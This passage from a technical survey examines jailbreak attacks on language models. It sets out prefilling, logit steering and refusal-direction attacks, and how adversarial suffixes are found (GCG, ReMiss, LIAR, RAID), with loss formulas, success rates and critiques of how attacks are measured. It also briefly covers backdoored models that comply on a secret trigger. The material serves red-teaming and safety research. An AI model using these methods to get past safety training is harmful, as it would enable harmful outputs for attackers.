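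The gap also affects how much steering a decoding-time attack needs. The leading agreeing token overtakes the leading refusal token once α exceeds the gap divided by the difference between their estimated safety rewards. An adversarial suffix instead closes the gap by changing the prompt, which changes the logits the model computes.

The aligned models' most likely first token was on the refusal list for 92.1–98.8% of the prompts, so the first position is a reasonable place to measure. But the gap ignores every opening that is on neither list. Wang and colleagues found that steered harmful answers from Llama-2-chat began in more than 25 ways, including with names, numbers and "The". The Llama and Gemma base models have positive gaps in the table, although Qi and colleagues found that older base models from the same families usually complied. The gap may be missing compliant answers from these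 models, because a base model can answer a request without first agreeing to it.

The gap also doesn't measure what happens after the first token. A model with a small gap might agree and then refuse in the next sentence, and one with a large gap might never refuse once an attacker has forced the opening.

### Models that resist after an agreeing start

Wang and colleagues tested the opening and the steering separately. They started each response with the same generic phrase, which promised help and introduced a first step, then let the model continue with or without the value model. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-2-chat 7B in the format with human and assistant labels.

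| | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes its own opening | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Fixed agreeing opening | 10.3% | 28.4% |

Even after the fixed opening agreed to help, the model resisted about 90% of the requests. In one response, the first step it gave the user was to prepare a conscience. Steering the later tokens nearly tripled the ASR. These results suggest that the model's safety doesn't depend only on the opening. Vicuna fits that hypothesis much better. The fixed opening alone gave an ASR of 69.8%, and steering after it added less than one percentage point.

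The 10.3% for Llama-2-chat is far below the 42.1% that Qi and colleagues obtained from the same model with five prefilled tokens. The judges and test requests differed, but the different openings probably explain more of the gap. Qi and colleagues used the start of a real harmful answer to each request, whereas a generic phrase can still lead to a harmless sentence. The content of the opening may therefore matter as much as whether it agrees to the request.

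*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found less resistance in newer small models. When the response began with a short agreeing opening, four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters refused 5% or less of harmful requests. Among larger models, Qwen2.5 7B still refused 24% and a 14B Phi-3 model refused 15%, compared with 98% and 100% without the opening.

Kwon then tried to restore refusals in Qwen2.5 1.5B by adding a direction associated with harmful requests to the model's activations during a response window of about 20 tokens. Adding it over the first half of the window brought the refusal rate to 42%, compared with 41% for the whole window. The second half alone gave 6%, even at double strength, and the first position alone gave 9%. The critical stretch in this model was therefore early but several tokens long. A random direction of the same size restored refusal in about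 14% of cases, so part of the effect came simply from disturbing the model.

A forced opening seems to work because language models generally tend to continue the text they are given. Kwon blocked the early part of the response from using information in the forced opening, and harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25% even in a base model, which has no safety training to defeat. Lyu and colleagues found the same tendency later in a response. When they inserted a short harmful passage into a long refusal, the model often continued the passage and abandoned the refusal. The beginning of a response matters because it usually sets the direction, but later text can change it.

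Some training methods also build resistance beyond the first few tokens. In the 2026 paper *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, standard preference training still suppressed unsafe tokens 20 to 100 positions into a response, though a little over a third as strongly as a method that reached deeper. Qi and colleagues cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 42–57% to 3–5% by training on refusals that follow harmful beginnings, so shallow alignment results from the usual training and is not an unavoidable property of language models.

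### Depth through the network's layers

Depth can also refer to a model's layers, the successive stages of computation that turn the text so far into logits for the next token. The two kinds of depth are separate, so a model could identify a harmful request in an early layer even if its training affected only the first word of its response.

Ratnakar and Vats found that activations for harmful and harmless requests separate about 40% of the way through Qwen 2.5, but not until about 95% of the way through Llama 3.1. They conclude that Llama processes the two kinds of request identically until the last layers, where safety training acts as a removable wrapper.

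Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a signal for refusal in the intermediate activations of 13 chat models. They subtracted each model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. This gave one candidate direction for each layer and token position, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal. Removing that direction from all the model's activations made the model answer harmful requests. Adding it at a single layer made the model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of yoga.

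The two findings are compatible because the methods measure different things. Suppose the activations for two requests are lists of 4,096 numbers, each about 1 in size, and only one number differs between the lists, by 3. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, would be about 0.999, but that one number would be enough to tell the requests apart. Overall divergence can therefore be close to zero in layers that already contain a clear refusal signal, and later layers can amplify that signal into a difference in the predicted words.

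The refusal direction does contradict the stronger conclusion that Llama treats the requests identically until the end. A direction in an intermediate layer can control refusal only if later layers use it, and the models Arditi and colleagues tested included Llama 2 and Llama 3. They did not test Llama 3.1, which could be an exception, but such a large change between neighbouring versions seems unlikely.

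Besides the forced first word, Ratnakar and Vats' comparison with Arditi and colleagues' activation method on Llama 2 has the problem that the two methods were tested with different system prompts. The activation method's ASR of 22.6% was measured with Llama 2's default system prompt, which contains explicit safety instructions. Without that prompt, the method reached 79.9%, against 73% for Contrastive Logit Steering. Because Ratnakar and Vats replaced the default prompt with their own, the higher figure is the fairer comparison, and it removes the apparent advantage of acting on the logits.

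Other work suggests that a model's activations contain more information about harm than its refusals use. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) intervened on one model and found that refusal depended on a narrow harm signal, not on the wider set of activations behind the model's moral judgements. In Kwon's experiments, a simple classifier could still identify the requests as harmful from activations at the end of the prompt. A forced opening cannot change those activations, because the model computes them before it reads the response, but the result does mean that the failure to refuse did not come from a failure to detect harm.

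*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against applying exact layer numbers beyond the models tested. It adds that tracing some refusal behaviour to a few components doesn't show that safety as a whole is an added filter.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before their answer, which separates the first token from the decision to refuse. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that such models tend to begin with an agreeing word such as "Okay" whether the final answer is safe or harmful. The word starts the reasoning and doesn't show whether the model will comply. For these models, a logit gap measured at the first token could indicate agreement to requests that the model later refuses.

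The decision may still come early within the reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open models and found that fixing the chain of thought made the outcome much more predictable. In distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence of the chain of thought could fully determine whether the model refused. Removing a refusal direction increased harmful answers less reliably than in models without reasoning, and it noticeably damaged general abilities.

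Reasoning models can also lose their tendency to refuse late in their reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a classifier to estimate, from the activations at each token, how likely the model was to refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, this estimate stayed high through most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, including the reasoning version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop.

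Training can also deliberately set where in the response a model decides whether to refuse. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request before answering it. The divergence between the model's aligned and unaligned versions spread across the assessment, peaked near the token that recorded the decision, and then faded. The model's safety was still concentrated in one part of the response, but no longer in the first few tokens.

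An attacker who steers only the opening tokens of such a model's output could miss the tokens that determine whether it refuses. The earlier results on gpt-oss-120b are weak evidence for this. Steering only the opening tokens gave an ASR below 30%, but most of the rules that steered every token did no better.

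## How adversarial suffixes are found

An adversarial suffix aims to change the same opening tokens of the response as a decoding-time attack, but it alters the prompt and leaves the decoding rule unchanged. The attacker searches an enormous number of possible strings for one that, when added to the end of a request, makes the model itself rank an agreeing opening above a refusal.

### One swap at a time

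Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG. It starts with a request $x$, a suffix $s$ of arbitrary tokens, and a target opening $t$ that agrees to the request and restates it. The loss is minus the log-probability that the model gives to this opening:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(t \mid x, s) = -\sum_i \log p(t_i \mid x, s, t_{<i})$$

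The target opening restates the request to tie the model's agreement to that request. If the target were just an agreeing word, a suffix that made the model ignore the request and agree to tell a joke would also achieve a low loss. A complete harmful answer would also be a poor target, because a request has many possible answers and the loss would reward only one.

Tokens are hard to optimise because no token is a slightly adjusted version of another. A ten-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allow about 320,000 single-token swaps, and finding the true loss for each one means running the model again. GCG uses gradients to make a shortlist. It represents the token at each position as a list of numbers, with 1 for the current token and 0 for every other, and computes how the loss would respond to a small increase in each number. If $g_{i,v}$ is that response for token $v$ at position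 $i$, replacing the current token $u$ with $v$ changes the loss by roughly

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g_{i,v} - g_{i,u}$$

A single gradient computation gives this estimate for every token at every position. GCG keeps the most promising tokens for each position, randomly samples swaps from them, and runs the model on each to get the true loss. It adopts the swap with the lowest loss and repeats the process from the new suffix.

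In an invented example, the suffix consists of the placeholder tokens A, B and C, and its loss is 6.0.

| Swap | Estimated change in loss | True loss after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| A → D | −2.0 | 6.3 |
| B → E | −1.4 | 4.9 |
| C → F | −0.9 | 5.4 |
| C → G | +0.7 | Not tested |

GCG adopts the second swap, so the next suffix is A, E, C. The probability of the target opening rises from 0.25% to 0.74%. The first swap had the largest estimated drop in loss but actually raised it, because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and a swap is much larger. GCG adopts the best swap in the sample even when the resulting suffix is worse than the current one, so the loss can rise between rounds.

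An earlier method, AutoPrompt, works almost the same way as GCG, but it picks one position in advance and considers swaps only there. With the same number of trials per round, Zou and colleagues made Llama-2-chat 7B produce an exact harmful string in 57% of cases with GCG and 3% with AutoPrompt.

### One suffix for many requests and models

To find a suffix that works more widely, the attacker adds up the losses for several requests $x_j$, each with its own target opening $t_j$, and for several models $m$:

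$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_m \sum_j -\log p_m(t_j \mid x_j, s)$$

Gradients from different models can be added in the same way if the models share a vocabulary. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another each time the suffix worked on all the requests so far.

A single suffix optimised on 25 requests for Llama-2-chat 7B worked on 88% of them and on 84% of 100 new ones. Surprisingly, only 56% of searches succeeded when each request had its own. This may be because a suffix optimised for one request can lower the loss by exploiting a quirk of that request's target opening, while a shared suffix has to change something more general about how the model responds.

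They then used the open models Vicuna and Guanaco to find suffixes, which they sent to hosted models. The table gives the 2023 attack success rate (ASR) on 388 new requests.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Best of three short suffixes | 47.4% | 34.5% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

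The last row counts a request as a success if it worked with any of three short suffixes or with all three joined into one. PaLM 2 also had eight chances to comply for each suffix. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for two of the models, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes worked well on GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output. A longer search didn't always help. In one run on four open models, the attack success rate on hosted models rose while the loss was falling quickly, then declined as the loss continued to fall slowly. The later rounds seem to have overfitted the suffix to the open models.

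### Low loss without success

Even on the model used to compute it, the loss can be a poor guide to which suffix works best. In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) sampled suffixes throughout a GCG run and measured how often each one worked. The suffix with the lowest loss was not the most successful, either in the final round or over the whole run.

They attribute this mainly to the loss weighting all tokens in the target opening equally. Suppose the opening has ten tokens. With one suffix, the model gives the first token a probability of 1% and each later token 98%, for an average loss of 0.48. With another suffix, every token has a probability of 60%, for an average loss of 0.51. GCG selects the first suffix because its loss is lower, although the model would produce the intended first token only 1% of the time. The later tokens can have high probabilities because the loss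 computes each one as if the model had already written the target tokens before it.

A model can also produce the whole opening and still not answer. Among the responses that Zhou, Huang and colleagues collected, one agreed in its first sentence and apologised in the next, another agreed and then changed the subject, and a third repeated the opening and went no further. GCG's loss covers only the opening, so it does not distinguish these responses from a harmful answer.

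Their remedy adds a second loss that penalises a list of common refusal phrases:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{agree}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{refuse}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{refuse}} = -\sum_k \sum_i \log\left(1 - p_{k,i}\right)$$

Here $p_{k,i}$ is the probability of refusal phrase $k$ at position $i$ of the response, and $w$ sets the weight of the second loss. Refusals are a convenient target because they vary much less than harmful answers. A simpler penalty, $\log p_{k,i}$, would have no lower limit, so gains from making already rare phrases even rarer could outweigh the rest of the loss. Reducing a phrase's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million would lower that penalty by 6.9, but it lowers the penalty in the formula by only 0.001.

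Zhou, Huang and colleagues also wanted the first tokens of the agreeing opening to count more than the later ones. As printed, their formula multiplies each token's probability by a weight. When the logarithm is taken, those weights become an added constant, which doesn't change which suffix is best. Multiplying each token's log-probability by its weight would do what they describe.

The suffix searches used both losses on several open models released in 2024. A classifier labeled the responses to AdvBench requests as harmful or not.

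| Model | GCG | With refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2 7B | 65% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56% | 71% |

The new loss did better on all four, though only barely on Llama 3. Judging success by the absence of refusal phrases would have been unreliable. When GCG was used on Llama 3.1 with JailbreakBench requests, 67% of the responses contained no refusal phrases, but the classifier rated only 37% of the responses as harmful. This method would also have unfairly favored a loss that suppresses refusal phrases.

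### Closing the logit gap without gradients

Li and Liu target only the first token of the model's response. They search for a suffix that closes the refusal–affirmation logit gap, which is how far the logit of the highest-scoring refusal token exceeds that of the highest-scoring agreeing token. The search uses forward passes rather than gradients, and it considers only tokens that are already fairly likely to follow the request. The resulting suffixes mostly read like normal text, which helps them get past filters that look for gibberish.

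The search scores each candidate token, then adds the highest-scoring tokens to the suffix until the total exceeds the gap. The score combines the reduction in the gap with stand-ins for the reward and the KL penalty in safety training. When the three terms have equal weight, the two stand-ins together add only the reduction in the gap a second time and the change in the logit of a neutral token.

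The score picks out useful tokens. The top-scoring token narrowed the gap by 2.1 logit units in Llama, 2.5 in Gemma and 4.8 in Qwen. A random token from the same shortlist narrowed it by 1.0 in Llama and widened it in Gemma and Qwen. The median gap is above 12 in both the small Llama and Gemma models, so a suffix for either needs several such tokens.

Adding up token scores gives only a rough estimate of a suffix's effect, because the search scores each token as if it came directly after the request, and a token's effect depends on what precedes it. Li and Liu therefore also treat short phrases as single units and try the best pieces in different orders. They end every suffix with a brief phrase of agreement, which has a large effect of its own.

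### Searching with an implicit reward

The implicit reward, the difference in log-probability between an aligned model and its base model, can guide a search over prompts too. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, look for prompts where this reward ranks responses wrongly. For a refusal $y^+$ and a harmful response $y^-$, they define the reward gap

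$$\Delta(x) = \hat r(x, y^+) - \hat r(x, y^-)$$

A positive gap means the implicit reward is higher for the refusal, as it should be for a harmful request. The ReMiss method searches for a suffix that makes the gap as low as possible, preferably negative.

The gap contains GCG's loss, plus a term that penalises the refusal and two terms from the base model. The table uses invented log-probabilities for two fixed responses to show what the base model contributes.

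| Prompt | Aligned model: refusal | Aligned model: harmful | Base model: refusal | Base model: harmful | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | −2 | −20 | −6 | −8 | 16 |
| With suffix 1 | −32 | −20 | −36 | −8 | 16 |
| With suffix 2 | −12 | −7 | −9 | −8 | −4 |

Suffix 1 tells the model to avoid the word "sorry", which the refusal contains. Both models then assign that refusal a very low probability, but the aligned model can still refuse in other words. A search that used only the aligned model's two columns would rank suffix 1 higher, because the harmful response scores 12 above the refusal, compared with 5 for suffix 2. Suffix 1 doesn't change the reward gap, because it changes both models' probabilities by the same amount.

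This may be why ReMiss depends on having a second model. Against Llama-2-chat 7B, at least one of ten suffixes worked on 10.6% of test requests, but none worked when the base model's terms were removed. The second model doesn't have to be the target's own base model. With an unrelated 1.1-billion-parameter model, the success rate within ten attempts was again 10.6%, though the first-attempt rate fell from 4.8% to zero.

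On Vicuna 13B, the reward gap was a much better predictor than GCG's loss of which prompts would work. Given one successful prompt and one failed prompt, the gap ranked them correctly 97% of the time and the loss 82%. The comparison is probably biased toward the gap, because Xie and colleagues defined success as the absence of refusal phrases, and the gap directly measures how likely a refusal is.

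They also tested the gap on models deliberately trained to comply whenever a secret trigger appeared. The gap was negative for about 20% of requests without a trigger and nearly 99% with the right one. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the harmful responses in the test came from the same models with the trigger present, so a model that had learned its trigger would almost inevitably favour them.

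ReMiss needs only the log-probabilities that the target model gives to particular responses, not the model's gradients. It uses the suffixes it finds to train another language model, which can then write a suffix for a new request within seconds.

### Sampling suffixes and keeping the best

Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *LIAR*, go a step further and apply the mathematics of alignment to the model that writes the suffixes. Let $\rho_0(q \mid x)$ be the probability that an ordinary language model continues the request $x$ with the suffix $q$, and let $R(x,q)$ be a reward that is higher when the target is more likely to comply. Maximising that reward with a KL penalty has the familiar solution:

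$$\rho^*(q \mid x) \;\propto\; \rho_0(q \mid x)\, e^{R(x,q)/\beta}$$

Emulated disalignment uses this form for responses, with the safety reward reversed, and LIAR uses it for prompts. As with responses, nobody can sample from the exact distribution, so Beetham and colleagues use best-of-N sampling, which draws N suffixes and keeps the one with the highest reward. Their suffixes come from GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with no safety training. In practice, they send each suffix to the target model and check whether it refuses, which requires no access to logits.

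On Vicuna 7B, a single suffix worked 12.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 suffixes worked for 97.1% of requests. On Llama-2-chat 7B, the figures were 0.65% and 3.85%. If all requests were equally vulnerable, 100 attempts at 0.65% would have succeeded on about 48% of them. They succeeded on only four of 104, so the successes were concentrated in a few vulnerable requests, and drawing more samples would probably have added little. GCG, which ran a separate search for each request, succeeded on 23.7%.

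Even these figures may be too high. Beetham and colleagues looked for refusal phrases only in the first 30 or so tokens, so they counted responses that agreed at first and refused later as successful attacks. They also note that a long suffix can change the request's meaning, and the target model may then be answering a harmless question.

### The signal and the place of intervention

Attackers have also taken a signal from a model's activations and used it to choose prompts. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, use the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues removed from activations to stop a model refusing. RAID leaves the model unchanged and looks for a suffix that moves the activations away from that direction. If $a$ is the activation at the end of the suffix, $d$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and $r$ is the average activation when the model refuses, part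 of its loss is

$$\max\left(0,\; \|a - p\| - \|a - r\| + m\right), \qquad p = a - (d \cdot a)\,d$$

The point $p$ is the activation with the refusal direction removed, so the first distance measures how much of that direction the activation contains. The loss is zero when the activation is closer to $p$ than to a typical refusal by at least the margin $m$.

RAID also avoids swapping tokens during the search. Instead, it optimises embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, which can change by small amounts. The optimised embeddings usually fall between those of real tokens, so a final step looks for a fluent string with embeddings close to them. This conversion may weaken the attack.

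The same kind of signal can therefore guide quite different attacks:

| Signal | Applied to the output or activations | Applied to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | Emulated disalignment | ReMiss (Xie and colleagues) |
| A check on the response | The search in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* | LIAR (Beetham and colleagues) |
| Refusal direction | Arditi and colleagues' activation attack | RAID (Nguyen and colleagues) |

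How much a signal can achieve still depends on where the attacker applies it. At the decoding step, the attacker can increase α until the preferred token ranks first. A prompt attack has no equivalent setting and works only if some string makes the model itself compute a different output. On Llama-2-chat 7B, ReMiss narrowed the reward gap but did not make it negative for any test request.

### Results on newer models

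Published success rates for GCG vary widely. For suffixes tested on new requests to Llama-2-chat 7B, Zou and colleagues reported 84%, while Xie and colleagues reproduced a figure of 1.0% from another paper. The judge, the system prompt and luck in the search could all contribute. When Zhou, Huang and colleagues sent their best suffixes to GPT-3.5, the success rate was above 90%, but it dropped to zero when they added a default system prompt.

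In their 2026 paper, Li and Liu tested suffixes on 13 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They counted a response as a success only if it complied and stayed on topic. Their own suffixes and the GCG suffixes both ended with an agreeing phrase, which was slightly longer for GCG. As a control, they tested the longer phrase alone. The table gives the ASR on AdvBench for the five largest models. On all five, the shorter phrase alone did worse than the longer one alone.

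| Model | Longer phrase alone | GCG suffix and longer phrase | One logit-gap suffix and shorter phrase | Any of eight logit-gap suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.4% | 55.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.2% | 2.9% | 15.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 21.7% | 25.2% | 67.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 34.4% | 34.4% | 33.5% | 95.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.5% | 6.4% | 14.0% | 37.9% |

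The GCG suffixes contributed almost nothing. Across all 13 models, the longer phrase had an average ASR of 35.0% alone, 34.6% with a GCG suffix before it, and 33.2% with random characters before it. However, Li and Liu searched for suffixes only on the smallest model in each family, so the results for the larger models test whether those suffixes transfer. Running GCG directly on each larger model might have worked better.

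Repeated attempts raise the eight-suffix results. With eight attempts each, the average attack success rate was 54.4% for random characters, 64.7% for GCG and 76.9% for the logit-gap suffixes. The logit-gap suffixes did better than the GCG suffixes because they tended to fail on different requests from one another. This was partly because they came from two search methods with several objectives, while the GCG suffixes differed only in their random starting points.

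Suffixes transferred unevenly between model families. Eight suffixes found on other models had a combined ASR of 92.7% on Mistral 7B. On gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open-weight reasoning model, the best result was 50.4%, compared with a baseline of 41.5%.

Evidence that suffixes transfer to hosted models has become much weaker since 2023. Zhou, Huang and colleagues could not get any suffix, from GCG or from their own method, to work on the GPT-4, Claude or Gemini families. Li and Liu's suffixes had an ASR of 5.4% on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, compared with 4.0% for the longer agreeing phrase alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Searching directly on a hosted model would also be difficult. When Li and Liu limited their search to the 20 highest log-probabilities, as an interface might, it chose the same first token as the full search on at most 18% of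 prompts.

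## Comparing the two kinds of attack

Wu and colleagues class both GCG and logit-based attacks as white-box methods, which use a model's internals. But GCG needs this access only while searching for a suffix, and the search can run on a different model from the target. Logit steering needs access to the target itself for every token generated, which in practice mostly limits it to open-weight models on the attacker's own machine.

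| | Adversarial suffix | Logit steering |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the target | Text in and text out, once the attacker has a suffix | Log-probabilities, and control over each token |
| Extra models | An open model to search on, if the target is closed | Two small models, a base model or a value model; none if the attacker contrasts two prompts |
| One-off cost | A search of many rounds, for each request or for one shared suffix | None, or the training of a small helper or value model |
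| Cost per token | Almost nothing beyond a longer prompt | About 20% more computation for two 7B models beside a 70B target; three times the usual amount for contrasting prompts |
| Transfer | Sometimes works on new requests and other models, but less reliably on newer ones | The same helper works for any request, and for larger targets that share its vocabulary |
| Visible traces | The suffix is in the prompt, often as gibberish | None in the prompt |

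Steering takes far less computation than prompt search by published estimates, but these are rough. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a successful prompt search takes about 1,000 forward passes, which compute a model's predictions, and about 100 backward passes, which compute gradients. They count their own attack as one forward pass per response. GCG computes one gradient per round, so their figures would allow only ten trial swaps per round, which is probably too few. Their count for steering also leaves out training the helper model, which takes about 100 backward passes by their own estimate for fine-tuning, though on a small model and only once.

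### Direct comparisons

Zhao and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same targets. On AdvBench, GCG had an attack success rate (ASR) of 25.4% on Llama-2-chat 13B and 56.2% on the 70B model, compared with 99.4% and 99.2% for weak-to-strong jailbreaking. On MaliciousInstruct, GCG's ASR was 26.0% on the 13B model and 79.0% on the 70B model, and weak-to-strong jailbreaking again reached 99% or more on both.

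However, they optimised a single GCG suffix on two Vicuna models, using 25 harmful requests, and then tried it on Llama 2 without running the search there. The steering attack used a helper from the target's own family, so it was better matched to Llama 2 than the suffix was.

Results from a single suffix also depend partly on luck. Three other prompt attacks in the same tests had attack success rates of 25–32% on the 13B model and 1–3% on the 70B model. Only the GCG suffix worked better on the larger model, and a second suffix might have worked better on the smaller one.

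GCG still seems to do worse than steering when it searches directly on Llama 2. Arditi and colleagues list HarmBench results for GCG on the three sizes of Llama 2. The ASR was 28.0–36.0% when GCG ran a separate search for each request, and 5.5–20.0% when it used one suffix for every request. Those tests kept Llama 2's default system prompt, and a trained classifier judged the responses. When Zhao and colleagues added a system prompt in their tests, weak-to-strong jailbreaking still had an ASR of at least 96.5%, though they judged success by the absence of refusal phrases. Steering probably works better than GCG on Llama 2, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

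Ratnakar and Vats report an even larger gap on a newer model. On JailbreakBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B, GCG took about 15 minutes per request and had an ASR of 5%, while Contrastive Logit Steering took about one second and had an ASR of 95%. On Qwen2.5 7B, the ASR was 45% for GCG and 90% for Contrastive Logit Steering. They attribute GCG's low ASR on Llama 3.1 to newer safety training, which they believe has taught the model to resist such suffixes.

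A simpler explanation is that the search ran for only 100 rounds. When Zhou, Huang and colleagues used GCG on the same model and requests, their classifier rated 37% of the responses harmful. The two studies used different judges, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

Contrastive Logit Steering was also helped by forcing each response to start with an agreeing word, while GCG apparently was not. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which forcing such a word alone gave an attack success rate of 33% on Llama 2. A fair test would use the same forced opening for both attacks or for neither.

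Ratnakar and Vats also don't give the number of requests for this comparison. All six success rates are multiples of five, as they would be with 20 requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that comparisons from small evaluations can be unreliable. With 20 requests, the 95% confidence interval for an ASR of 95% would run from about 75% to almost 100%, and for an ASR of 5% from almost zero to about 25%. These intervals are far apart, so chance would not explain the gap on Llama 3.1, but the gap could still be much smaller against a longer search.

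The difference in speed depends on how often the attacker reuses a suffix. If a suffix from a 15-minute search worked on 900 requests, the search time would average one second per request, the same as steering. A shared suffix usually takes longer to find than a suffix for one request, but an attacker with many requests has to find it only once.

### When two success rates are comparable

Lu and colleagues chose not to compare their method with prompt attacks on harmful requests. They argue that a direct comparison under one protocol would be "misleading" because existing attacks assume different kinds of access and budgets. Their tests on harmful requests compare only different ways of combining logits.

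In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which requests the attacker might make, and what resources and information the attacker has. They consider two ASRs comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities and each ASR measures its own probability accurately.

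Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Enrolling more patients would make both numbers more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless. In the same way, testing more requests would not fix a comparison between a GCG suffix transferred from Vicuna and a helper built for Llama 2. That comparison is still useful for the narrower question of which would better serve an attacker who already had both.

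Few attackers have to choose between logit steering and adversarial suffixes. Logit steering has a higher attack success rate, but attackers with text-only access can't use it. Those who hold the weights can, and they gain nothing from a suffix's ability to transfer to other models.

### How success rates mislead

Even under one protocol, ranking attacks by attack success rate (ASR) can put them in the wrong order. The table gives Zhao and colleagues' AdvBench results for Llama-2-chat, including average harmfulness as rated by GPT-4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

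| Attack | 13B: ASR | 13B: harmfulness | 70B: ASR | 70B: harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix from Vicuna | 25.4% | 2.59 | 56.2% | 3.15 |
| Best of 20 temperatures | 94.0% | 2.43 | 80.3% | 1.75 |
| Weak-to-strong, base model as helper | 39.8% | 3.44 | 35.7% | 3.36 |
| Weak-to-strong, fine-tuned helper | 99.4% | 3.84 | 99.2% | 4.07 |

Changing only the sampling temperature ranks second by ASR on both models and last by harmfulness. On the 13B model, its ASR is more than three times GCG's, yet its responses are slightly less harmful on average. This is partly because ASR is measured by phrase matching, which counts even a vague or incoherent response as a success.

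The temperature attack also had more chances to succeed on each request. Zhao and colleagues sampled responses at 20 temperatures and kept the one that a scoring function rated highest. The other attacks used fixed sampling settings. If every attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, 20 attempts would succeed at least once for 94% of requests.

In an experiment with 100 MaliciousInstruct requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that temperature had little effect on the success rate of a single response, except at the highest settings. But it greatly changed how success was spread across requests, which matters when the attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose single responses succeed 5% of the time on average. At a low temperature, five requests in 100 might always succeed and the others never, so 20 attempts per request would still give an ASR of 5%. At a higher temperature, each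 request might succeed 5% of the time, so 20 attempts would give an ASR of 64%.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models how the attack success rate (ASR) of attacks that try many random alterations of a prompt depends on the number of altered versions, the number of responses sampled from each, and the temperature. After fitting the model to data from at most 100 versions per request, Biroli could predict the ASR for 10,000. The model assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't describe the suffix attack GCG, which develops each suffix from the previous one. For both kinds of attack, though, an ASR is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

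Repeated attempts also magnify a judge's mistakes. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 3% of its responses. With one response per request, the ASR is 3%. If the attacker draws 20 responses and keeps any that the judge flags, the ASR rises to 46%. Using a separate scorer to choose the response reduces this problem, as long as the scorer and the judge make different mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues measured the ASR both ways to separate the two effects.

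Human checks help only if they include cases the judge is likely to get wrong. Zhao and colleagues had crowd workers assess 100 responses from weak-to-strong jailbreaking, and the workers agreed with phrase matching on whether each attack had succeeded. But the attack had an ASR of 99% on those requests, so a judge that labeled every response a success would have agreed with the workers almost as often. The check did not cover the temperature attack, where phrase matching seems least reliable.

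The harmfulness ratings also have weaknesses. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the workers' ratings, and the reward model's had a correlation of 0.43. Zhao and colleagues call these correlations strong, but they are closer to moderate. For three of the weakest attacks on the 70B model, GPT-4's reported average is between 0.3 and 0.6, even though the scale starts at 1. The large differences in the table are probably real, but the gap of 0.16 between GCG and the temperature attack on the 13B model may not be.

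### The jailbreak tax

A judge who finds an answer harmful may still not know whether it is correct. Checking instructions for something dangerous takes expertise, and there is usually no unrestricted version of the model to show how well it could have answered. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, then attacking the models and marking their answers.

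The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost under attack:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{free}} - A_{\mathrm{attack}}}{A_{\mathrm{free}}}$$

$A_{\mathrm{free}}$ is the model's accuracy before anyone made it refuse the subject. $A_{\mathrm{attack}}$ is its accuracy under attack, counting only the questions it answers. Suppose the unrestricted model gets 90% of 1,000 questions right, and the attacked model answers 800 of them, 600 correctly. The attack's success rate is 80%, $A_{\mathrm{attack}}$ is 75%, and the tax is (90 − 75)/90, or about 17%. Refusals don't affect the tax, so an attack can have a low success rate and a low tax.

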